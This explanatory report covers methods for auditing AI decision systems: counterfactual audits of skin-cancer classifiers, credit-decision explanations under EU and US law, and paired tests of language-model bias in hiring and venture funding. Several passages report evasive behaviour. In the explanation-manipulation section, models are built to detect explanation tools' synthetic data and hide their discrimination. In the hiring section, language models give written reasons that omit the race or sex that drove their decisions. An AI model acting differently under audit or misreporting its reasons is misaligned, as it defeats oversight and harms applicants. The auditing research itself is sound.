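The team first measured how well each classifier separated melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. All five did poorly on the only test set that none of them could have trained on, 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics. The cases were probably unusually difficult, since each lesion had looked worrying enough for a doctor to biopsy it.

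### Altering an image until the verdict changes

A counterfactual image is a version of a real image, altered so that the classifier gives a different verdict. To make them, the researchers trained a second neural network, a generator, for each classifier. The generator receives a photograph and a target score, and training pushes it to minimise

loss = *L*(realism) + 3 × *L*(restoration) + *L*(score).

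The first term is high if another network can tell the altered image from a real photograph. The second is high if the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original. This term discourages the generator from drawing a completely different lesion. The third is high if the classifier's score misses the target. In one example, Scanoma gave a photograph a score of 0.82, its "benign" version 0.08 and its "malignant" version 0.94. The versions differed in the lesion's pigment and in the brown spots on the skin around it.

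The audit then went as follows:

1. The generators made a benign and a malignant version of each photograph for each classifier.
2. The team discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and pairs with visible flaws. It kept only photographs that passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary ones.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order. They did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version it had rated malignant.
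4. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw, at first entirely in their own words. After 100 pairs each, the team grouped their descriptions into a standard list to speed up the work.
5. For each classifier, the team calculated the share of pairs in which the dermatologists had noted each feature, and whether it was more prominent in the benign or the malignant versions.

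The 192 photographs and five classifiers produced 960 pairs. Each dermatologist needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours in total. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

The approach also works outside dermatology. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar method for models that analyze eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

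### What the dermatologists saw

All five classifiers used some features that dermatologists also use, along with others that have little or no medical basis.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant, for all five | Yes |
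| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant for some, especially SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier | Not in standard guidelines, but may reflect sun damage |
| Hair | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary ones | No |
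| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No |
| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |

For every classifier, the most common difference between the paired images was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. ModelDerm treated darkness as a sign of a harmless lesion in dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never trained on.

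The classifiers differed most in how they used the surrounding skin. A pinker image could make one classifier rate a lesion as safer and another rate it as more dangerous. DeGrave explained in Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that the pinkness could come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance. If so, two phones could give the same person different results.

Some apparent shortcuts may contain medical information. DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. A classifier that treats brown spots as a sign of cancer may therefore be using a real, if indirect, clue, though treating them as a sign that a mole is harmless is harder to defend.

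The altered images also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma wrongly rated one harmless lesion as malignant because the lesion was dark and had an irregular network of pigment. The dermatologists would have taken a biopsy for the same reasons. Another false alarm occurred partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture, which no dermatologist would treat as a warning.

The team also made three types of saliency map, including Grad-CAM, for comparison. It learned from them only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even this finding depended on the type of map.

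### How much the altered images prove

An altered image usually differs from the original in several ways at once, and some of the differences may be irrelevant to the classifier. For example, if melanomas in the training images tend to be larger, the generator might enlarge a lesion because that makes it look more like a typical melanoma, even if size doesn't affect the classifier's output.

DeGrave and colleagues found that the original version of their technique could change image features that the classifier did not use. They trained a classifier on images without red dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma image used to train the technique's image generator. The original technique changed the dot, although the classifier could not have learned to associate it with melanoma. The revised technique left the dot unchanged.

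One artificial dot is limited evidence about dozens of natural features, so the team also tested colour directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 images in their dermoscopic collection and recorded how the scores changed. Each classifier's scores moved in the direction the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. With a threshold of 0.5, that would change the classification of an image scored 0.6 from malignant to benign.

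The team could not run this check on most other features because no available tool could reliably alter one, such as by adding an irregular pigment network, without changing anything else. The audit also cannot show how features interact, such as whether hair matters only when a lesion is pale.

The descriptions depend on what people notice and can name. Randomizing the order and hiding the verdicts made it harder for the dermatologists to find what they expected. The two usually agreed on which features differed and in which direction, but not on how often, so small differences between percentages mean little. Both dermatologists also co-wrote the study, and others might have described or grouped the features differently.

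A classifier may also use patterns that no dermatologist would recognise. Models can infer a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult. The generators are probably poor at making large changes in shape, so the audit may also have missed a classifier's reliance on the size of a lesion.

Even a complete list of sensible features would not show that a classifier is accurate, because it could still weight them badly. When the dermatologists chose the more suspicious image in each pair, their choices matched Scanoma's output most often, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

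The audit also examined the models separately from their apps. Smart Skin Cancer Detection asks users to draw a box around the lesion, but the researchers cropped the centre of each image instead. This focus on models is common. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

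### Skin tone and lighting

In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, had reported with other colleagues that skin-cancer classifiers performed worse on darker skin. In the audit, the malignant versions of images often had darker skin around the lesion, which may explain the difference. This was especially true of images made for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which had been trained on mostly light skin.

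The researchers became more cautious about this result as they revised the paper. In the first version, they wrote that their method had uncovered the bias against dark skin and helped explain how it arises. The version in DeGrave's thesis describes only possible explanations, because darker skin in an altered image could represent either a darker skin tone or poorer lighting. The team tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of images in three ways, but the results varied depending on which way they used.

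A classifier that responds only to lighting could still be less accurate for people with dark skin. Camera makers have often designed exposure and colour settings around light skin, and a flash can produce more distracting reflections on dark skin. Researchers would need photographs of similar lesions on different skin tones under the same controlled lighting to find the cause.

The Stanford photographs include many people with dark skin but also rare conditions, so the classifiers' poor overall results on them do not show how much skin tone contributed.

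### Searching for shortcuts before training

Generating and describing altered images takes weeks for each model. Several newer tools instead search a dataset for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration described an early tool in *Data AUDIT* (2023) and a more general version, G-AUDIT, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025).

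G-AUDIT calculates two quantities for each attribute of the data, such as the camera or the presence of a ruler. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a model can recognise the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

Clinics that specialise in cancer often place a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. Suppose half of 1,000 images show cancer, and a ruler appears in 400 of the cancer images and 100 of the others. An image with a ruler then has an 80% chance of showing cancer, compared with 50% for the whole set. Knowing whether each image has a ruler gives an average of 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, out of a possible 1. A network can also detect a ruler easily. The name of a patient's insurer might predict cancer equally well, but an image classifier cannot use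 it if it leaves no trace in the picture.

To test the earlier tool, its developers inserted artificial marks into medical images, varied how strongly the marks were linked to the diagnosis, and trained hundreds of models. The tool reliably identified the marks that biased the models, even when they were nearly invisible. When the developers applied G-AUDIT to a real image dataset, the riskiest attributes were image height, image width and year of collection, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An auditor who looked only for demographic bias would have missed these risks.

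Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* describes another such tool, AEquity, which researchers have used to find and reduce bias in a chest X-ray dataset.

Screening a dataset takes less work than auditing every model trained on it, but it can only identify suspected shortcuts. It can assess only attributes that someone has recorded, so it will miss a ruler that nobody has noted. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real symptom, since the darkness of a lesion would score high on both measures too. And a model might not use a shortcut that is present in its training data. To find out whether it does, an auditor still has to change the attribute in test images and see whether the model's score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the pink tint.

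## The reasons an Austrian credit score owed a refused customer

The researchers who audited the skin-cancer classifiers wanted to know how each model behaved in general. Someone refused by a lender usually wants the reasons for one decision, and in some places has a legal right to them. The usefulness of that right depends on what counts as a reason and whether anyone can check it.

### A refusal over €10 a month

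An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People have a right to this under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

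According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The score she received showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

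Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which consulted an expert. The expert said the company would have to disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. It would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

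### What the court required

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and easily understandable form. People need to understand the reasons for a decision to contest it properly, and the explanation exists for that purpose.

A complex formula does not meet this standard, because most customers could not work out from it why they were refused, and neither does a detailed account of every step in the calculation. But a company cannot use the complexity of its system to justify a vague summary. CK could not learn from "equal weighting" which data had counted against her, or why the score she saw differed from the one behind the refusal. The CJEU ruled that the company's explanation had to cover any such difference.

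The court also suggested that the company could explain a result by telling the customer how far different data would have changed it (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If CK had learned, for example, that she would have passed with a different address, she could have checked the address on file or argued that it should not matter. The court left the Vienna judges to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in her case.

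Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. An expert working for the court could therefore check a formula that the customer never sees.

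This right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. The CJEU had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, a scoring company could have said that the phone company made the decision, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

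### What Article 86 and US law add

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with a system's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The organisation that uses the system, which would be the phone operator in a case like CK's, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

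Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the article therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because the new Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated assessment. Member states have had to apply that directive since 20 November 2026. But an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments is generally not a credit agreement under the directive, so customers like CK may still need the GDPR or Article 86.

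It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It kept that date for Article 86 but postponed most rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until December 2027, while a customer could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of systems. Systems already in use by then will generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so an old credit score might stay outside it for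 years.

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, added that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons.

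A US notice may still give "length of employment" as a reason without stating how it counted against the applicant or how long would have been enough. An explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would include the length required.

### Calculating what raised a score

Suppose the invented bank from the first section now uses a simpler model. It scores an applicant's risk of default in points and refuses anyone who scores above 30:

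- Every applicant starts with 2 points.
- Each percentage point of income spent on debts adds 0.4 points.
- Each recent missed payment adds 2 points, or 5 if debts take more than 40% of income.
- Less than 12 months in the current job adds 6 points.

Anna spends 50% of her income on debts, has missed one payment and has been in her job for ten months. She scores 2 + 20 + 5 + 6 = 33, so the bank refuses her. A typical customer spends 20% on debts, has missed no payments and has had the same job for years, which gives a score of 10. An explanation can divide the 23-point difference among Anna's three features.

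Shapley values are a common way of doing this. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. An analyst starts with the typical customer's data, replaces one feature at a time with Anna's, and records how much each replacement raises the score. The analyst then repeats this for every possible order of the features and averages the results for each feature.

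| Order of replacement | Debts | Missed payment | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, missed payment, job | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Debts, job, missed payment | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed payment, debts, job | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Missed payment, job, debts | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Job, debts, missed payment | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Job, missed payment, debts | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| **Average** | **13.5** | **3.5** | **6** |

The order matters because a missed payment adds three extra points when debts are high. Whichever of the two features comes second gets those three points, so averaging splits them equally. The averages add up to 23. Anna's debts are the main reason for her high score.

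For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is a set of other features already replaced, *v* is the resulting score, and the sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 20 features there are more than two billion billion orders, so programs such as SHAP use shortcuts or estimate the values from a sample.

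### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision, usually the smallest one. To compare months of employment with percentages of income, the bank needs a common scale. It can divide each change by *sᵢ*, the typical spread of that feature among applicants:

distance = Σ |new valueᵢ − old valueᵢ| / *sᵢ*.

Suppose the spread is 15 percentage points for debts, one for missed payments and 40 months for time in the job. Anna would have passed if her debts had taken 42.5% of her income, which is a distance of 7.5/15, or 0.5. She would also have passed without the missed payment, with a score of 28, at a distance of 1. Two more months in her job would have given her a passing score of 27, at a distance of 2/40, or 0.05. This is the smallest distance, so the counterfactual explanation is her short time in the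 job.

Both explanations are correct. The Shapley values explain why Anna's score is so much higher than a typical customer's, and the counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have let her pass. If she wants to reapply soon, the counterfactual is more useful. If she suspects a mistake in her file, the Shapley values suggest checking the debt figure first.

The smallest change may also be impossible for the customer to make. In Górski's example, a borrower cannot become younger but can cancel some credit cards. Methods for "actionable recourse" therefore consider only changes that a person could make. Even then, the advice may be out of date if the lender changes its model before the person reapplies.

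### How the choice of method changes the reasons

Shapley values depend on the comparison group. Suppose the bank compares Anna with someone it narrowly approved, who spends 45% of income on debts, has missed one payment and has been in the same job for five years. That person scores 25, which is 8 points more than Anna. Her debts now account for 2 of those points, her missed payment for none and her time in her job for 6. Her time in her job has become the main reason for her lower score, although the model and her data are the same.

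The official commentary on US credit rules lets a lender select the reasons it gives by comparing an applicant with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Two lenders with identical models could therefore send Anna different reasons and both comply with the rules.

Closely related features cause another problem. Suppose the bank gets nearly identical debt figures from three credit agencies and uses their average. Debts would matter as much as before, but their contribution, compared with the typical customer, would be split into three Shapley values of about 4.75 each. Anna's job, still at 6, would then become the largest single reason.

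Versions of the method also differ in how they handle combinations of data that rarely or never occur. Some replace each feature independently, so they may score an imaginary 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Others keep the usual relationships between features, but can attribute part of a score to a feature that the model does not use but that is correlated with one it does.

Explanation methods also disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six popular methods on several kinds of data, including credit records, and found that the methods often ranked features differently. Data scientists often settled such disagreements by personal preference or rules of thumb.

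Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, warn that an institution can choose an explanation method after the fact to make its model look less biased. A dishonest developer can also design the model to mislead the explanation method. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial data that explanation programs generate, so the explanations often hid the discrimination.

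### Making reasons harder to manipulate

One reply to these objections is to use a model that people can read. Anna's bank has only four rules, so anyone can see that a missed payment counts more against someone with high debts. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones on data in tables, and that people should use simple models for high-stakes decisions. A readable model removes doubt about how the lender calculated the score, but someone still has to choose which parts to call the main reasons, such as Anna's debts or her job.

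A lender could also commit to one method of explaining its decisions before it makes any. It would publish the comparison group, how it treats related features and the number of reasons it will give, and use the same settings for everyone. The settings could still be wrong, but the lender could no longer choose a different method for each complaint, and a regulator could object to a poor choice before it affected anyone.

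Kareem and Çeliktaş also want lenders to publish a causal diagram before using a model. The diagram would show how the model's variables influence one another and mark which routes from, say, gender to the decision are acceptable. A lender might allow gender to affect the decision through debt but forbid a direct effect. The proposed "causal harm rate" is the share of applicants whose result would change if their gender changed and affected the decision only through the forbidden routes. A signed record for each decision would refer to the published diagram, so that the lender could not quietly replace it.

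The researchers tested this on simulated loan applicants. When the simulation discriminated directly against women, the harm rate was 0.430. When they left the discriminatory route out of the diagram, the rate fell to 0.012, the same as in a simulation with no added discrimination. A lender that publishes a false diagram in advance could therefore pass the test. Adding an unnecessary route changed the rate only slightly, to 0.445, which suggests that regulators should insist on including doubtful routes.

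Comparing approval rates, a much simpler check, would have caught the problem. In that simulation the lender approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women, an impact ratio of 0.36. This ratio cannot show whether the gap has an acceptable cause, but it does not depend on the lender's diagram.

Górski thinks all these technical methods miss part of what a refused customer needs. He proposes "justifiable AI", which would require the lender to give a legal justification for its decision as well as an explanation. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, for example, a lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. If an explanation shows that Anna's address lowered her chances, the lender would also have to show that it was allowed to consider it. This would give her more to challenge. But a lender could write a convincing justification for reasons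 the model did not use, so someone would still have to check that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

### Testing whether a stated reason is true

An auditor who can run the model can check the reasons in a sample of refusal notices:

1. Obtain the exact data and model version behind each decision and recalculate the score. If the result differs from the original, the records are wrong or incomplete.
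2. Change the feature named in the notice to the value that should have been enough, leave everything else alone, and calculate the score again.
3. Change features that the notice does not name by comparable amounts. If one of them matters more, the notice may have left out a main reason.
4. Repeat the test on a random sample of notices and report how many fail, with separate figures for different groups of applicants.

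The first step would probably have exposed the contradiction in CK's case, because the score she received did not match the refusal. In Anna's case, changing her length of employment from 10 months to 12 lowers the score from 33 to 27, so a notice that gave her length of employment as the reason would pass. If the notice gave her time at her current address as the reason, changing that time would not change the score, and the auditor would know the reason was false.

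A reason can be true even if changing that one circumstance would not reverse the decision. If Anna spent 70% of her income on debts, her risk score would be 41. Two more months in her job would lower it to 35, and the bank would still refuse her. She could truthfully be told that her short employment raised her risk score, but not that she would have passed with two more months in her job. An auditor therefore has to test the exact claim in the notice.

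The changes also need to be realistic. Raising someone's income without changing the share of it that goes to debts may create an applicant who could not exist, and a model like Slack's might detect the test. Auditors can reduce this risk by also comparing pairs of real applicants who differ mainly in the named feature.

### Whether reasons help people contest decisions

Górski argues that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on, so lenders formally comply with the law without helping anyone. He bases this mainly on legal analysis and experience of developing such systems, and does not measure how often customers succeed with and without an explanation.

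Experiments have mostly measured people's opinions and understanding. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a loan decision. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. In 2022 Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict a simple AI system's decisions. Counterfactual explanations helped them predict more accurately than no explanation, but no more accurately than explanations that named a cause. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how much an explanation helps. Neither experiment tested whether people could get a wrong decision overturned.

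An older US study did measure corrections, though participants saw their data and not a lender's reasons. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that it had helped about 1,000 consumers check their credit reports and dispute mistakes. About a fifth had at least one report corrected, and about 5% moved into a better risk category as a result. Those participants had an expert to guide them through their files, whereas CK was still in court trying to get her explanation more than five years after a final ruling in her favour.

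## Language models that judge founders and job applicants

Unlike a credit score, which someone has to explain, a language model can read a résumé or a business plan and return a decision with a fluent paragraph of reasons. Employers and investors can buy this service from an AI company without seeing the model or its training data. An outside auditor has no more access than they do, but can test the model on invented applications.

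### How a paired test works

In a paired test, the auditor sends the model two files identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, sex or university. Economists have long tested human employers in a similar way. A model is easier to test because the auditor can make each request separately, so that the first file does not influence the answer to the second. The auditor can also repeat each request many times, since a model may answer the same question differently.

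Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 résumés twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The model accepts both versions of 500 résumés and rejects both versions of 410. It accepts only the woman's version of 60 and only the man's version of 30. The acceptance rate is therefore 56% for women and 53% for men. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, uses only the pairs with different answers:

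χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

This is well above 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. If the auditor had compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men, the same gap of three percentage points would not have been significant.

Since nothing else in the file changes, the changed detail must have caused any consistent difference in the answers. Like the impact ratio, the test needs no record of job performance, so it cannot show whether the model picks good employees or whether a preference has a legitimate basis. A name can also suggest age, class or immigrant background, so the auditor may not know which association the model responded to.

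Real applicants differ in more than their names. A model that ignores names but favours résumés that mention rugby could pass the test and still select more men. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare the selection rates of real male and female applicants, as New York's impact ratio does.

### A simulated venture fund

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used a paired test to measure how long an audit result stays true. The study simulated a venture capital fund. Each prompt described a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages and gave the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros.

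Facchini combined 36 names, for men and women of six origins, with six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented elite education, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented the rest. Facchini sent each of the 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. The first runs, in September 2025, covered models from four providers. Facchini tested models from five providers in September 2026 and again five weeks later, this time with five additional business ideas. The three rounds took 248,400 calls.

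In all 16 runs with the language tool, founders from elite universities received more money on average than other founders. The runs covered ten models, some of which Facchini tested more than once. The table shows the average gap between the two groups, counting a refusal as zero euros. The figures in brackets are Cohen's *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 |
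|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: €16,950 (0.47) | GPT-4.1: €12,966 (0.37); GPT-5.6 Sol: €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash: €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: €31,421 (0.24) | V4 Pro: €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | Large 2411: €24,084 (0.23) | Large 2512: €19,691 (0.51) |
| Anthropic | Not tested | Claude Fable 5.1: €36,709 (0.71) |

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Mistral's gap shrank by about €4,400, but *d* more than doubled because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

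### The same model a year later

By September 2026, GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models that Facchini could test again under its old name. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral had retired Large 2411. Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the hosting service Facchini had used.

GPT-4.1 kept about four fifths of its preference for elite universities as measured by *d*, and about three quarters as measured in euros. Almost all of the decline was in the gap between Harvard and Utah, which fell from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps between the two British universities and between the two Chinese ones barely changed. In 2025 the model had also given more money to founders with French names than to those with White American names (*d* = 0.30), but this difference had disappeared a year later.

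The prompts were identical in both years, so their wording cannot explain the change. A repeat after five weeks gave a *d* of 0.38 for elite universities, close to the 0.37 in September. The drop from 0.47 is therefore probably larger than the usual variation between runs.

The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect. When Facchini tested all nine effects together, the difference between the years was significant (p = 0.005). But the calls shared only 36 names, so they were not independent. When Facchini allowed for this, the fall in preference for elite universities was not significant by itself.

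DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them €30,435 more when it invested. Its replacement cut the difference in amount to €9,403 but funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often. An auditor who looked only at the amounts that funded founders received would have reported a large improvement, although the total gap had more than doubled.

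Some current models may change even faster. Between September and October 2026, the gap for Claude Fable 5.1 almost doubled, to about €71,000, with no change in the model's name. Facchini ran each current model only twice, so this could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Version drift, product drift and notice periods

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Google did this in October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its online changelog but not in the answers themselves.

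An outsider usually can't tell which kind has occurred. Facchini suspects version drift in GPT-4.1 but cannot rule out that OpenAI replaced the model. The only record from 2025 of which model answered is the name in the code that sent the requests.

Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before they retire a generally available model with the notice they gave.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given |
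|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down in January 2027 |
| Google | No minimum | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The companies make these promises in documentation they can edit, and none of their standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. New York's law lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, which is longer than any of the notice periods.

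### Version records and repeat audits

Facchini proposes recording which version of the model produced each answer and running a new audit whenever the model changes. Auditors should also test a provider's successive models for the same bias, since a bias they all share will probably appear in the next model too. Organisations that use the models should keep their exact prompts and measure both the decision and the amount.

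A version record would have revealed Google's switch, but a name alone is not enough, since Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October. The record would also need to identify the settings and filters in use, which only the provider knows. Until providers disclose these, an organisation could repeat a small paired test every month and investigate if the result changed more than usual. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids most of the problem, because it decides when the model changes.

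### How far the finding reaches

Facchini's theory is that similarly trained models share biases that persist, even though the evidence for a bias applies only to the model tested and becomes outdated. The study supports this for one preference, for elite education, in one simulated task. This is an easy case because elite education is not a protected characteristic and investors may have some reason to value it, so it is unsurprising that models trained on similar text share the preference. The effects of founders' origins were much less stable, though each was based on only three names per sex, and Facchini did not check what people would infer from those names.

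The additional business ideas gave similar results. Elite founders had a significant advantage in 33 of 36 combinations of model and idea, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. But for each of the other five models, the size of the advantage varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 depending on the idea, so no single figure describes a model's bias. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds, so it needs to be tested on new data.

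In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented job candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often. In earlier experiments, human employers had responded positively to Black candidates 32% less often and to disabled candidates 41% less often.

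Every model with this final training preferred women, which supports the idea that a class of models shares a bias. Wang and colleagues also compared ten of these models with their earlier versions and found that the final training had made the preferences for women and Black candidates about five times as large. The earlier versions barely responded to qualifications either, so their small preferences are not evidence that they were fair.

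Other kinds of hiring software may have the opposite bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that models used to search and rank résumés favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. It also cites an experiment in which 528 people worked with simulated AI advisers biased towards some races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, so a human reviewer may do little to correct a biased model.

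### Hiring prompts with realistic details

A model can also pass a paired test in the laboratory but fail it in use, because users' prompts contain more information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés and changed only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With short prompts, the models showed almost no bias.

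The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its website, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

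Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the measurable bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the researchers told the models to be selective. An employer therefore can't easily tell from a general test whether its own prompt will lead to biased answers.

None of the written reasoning mentioned race or sex, even for the 63 résumés where Claude Sonnet 4's decision depended on which version it received. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at this model, which in one setting gave Black and female candidates interview rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Both times it noted long experience, a mostly military background and poor presentation, but it treated the weaknesses as minor for Williams and decisive for Baker.

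Some of the 63 decisions might have changed by chance, so race or sex may not have mattered in every case. But the 10-point gap across the résumés was not due to chance, and someone who read only the reasoning would not have found it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. One language model proposes details that might affect a decision, then writes versions of each application with and without them. The researchers count a detail as an undisclosed bias if it has a significant effect on the tested model's decisions but the model gives it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions.

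They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the undisclosed effects were between two and six percentage points, and those for sex and race favoured women and minorities. The search also found effects from details that nobody had specified in advance. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and one model preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not list it as a requirement.

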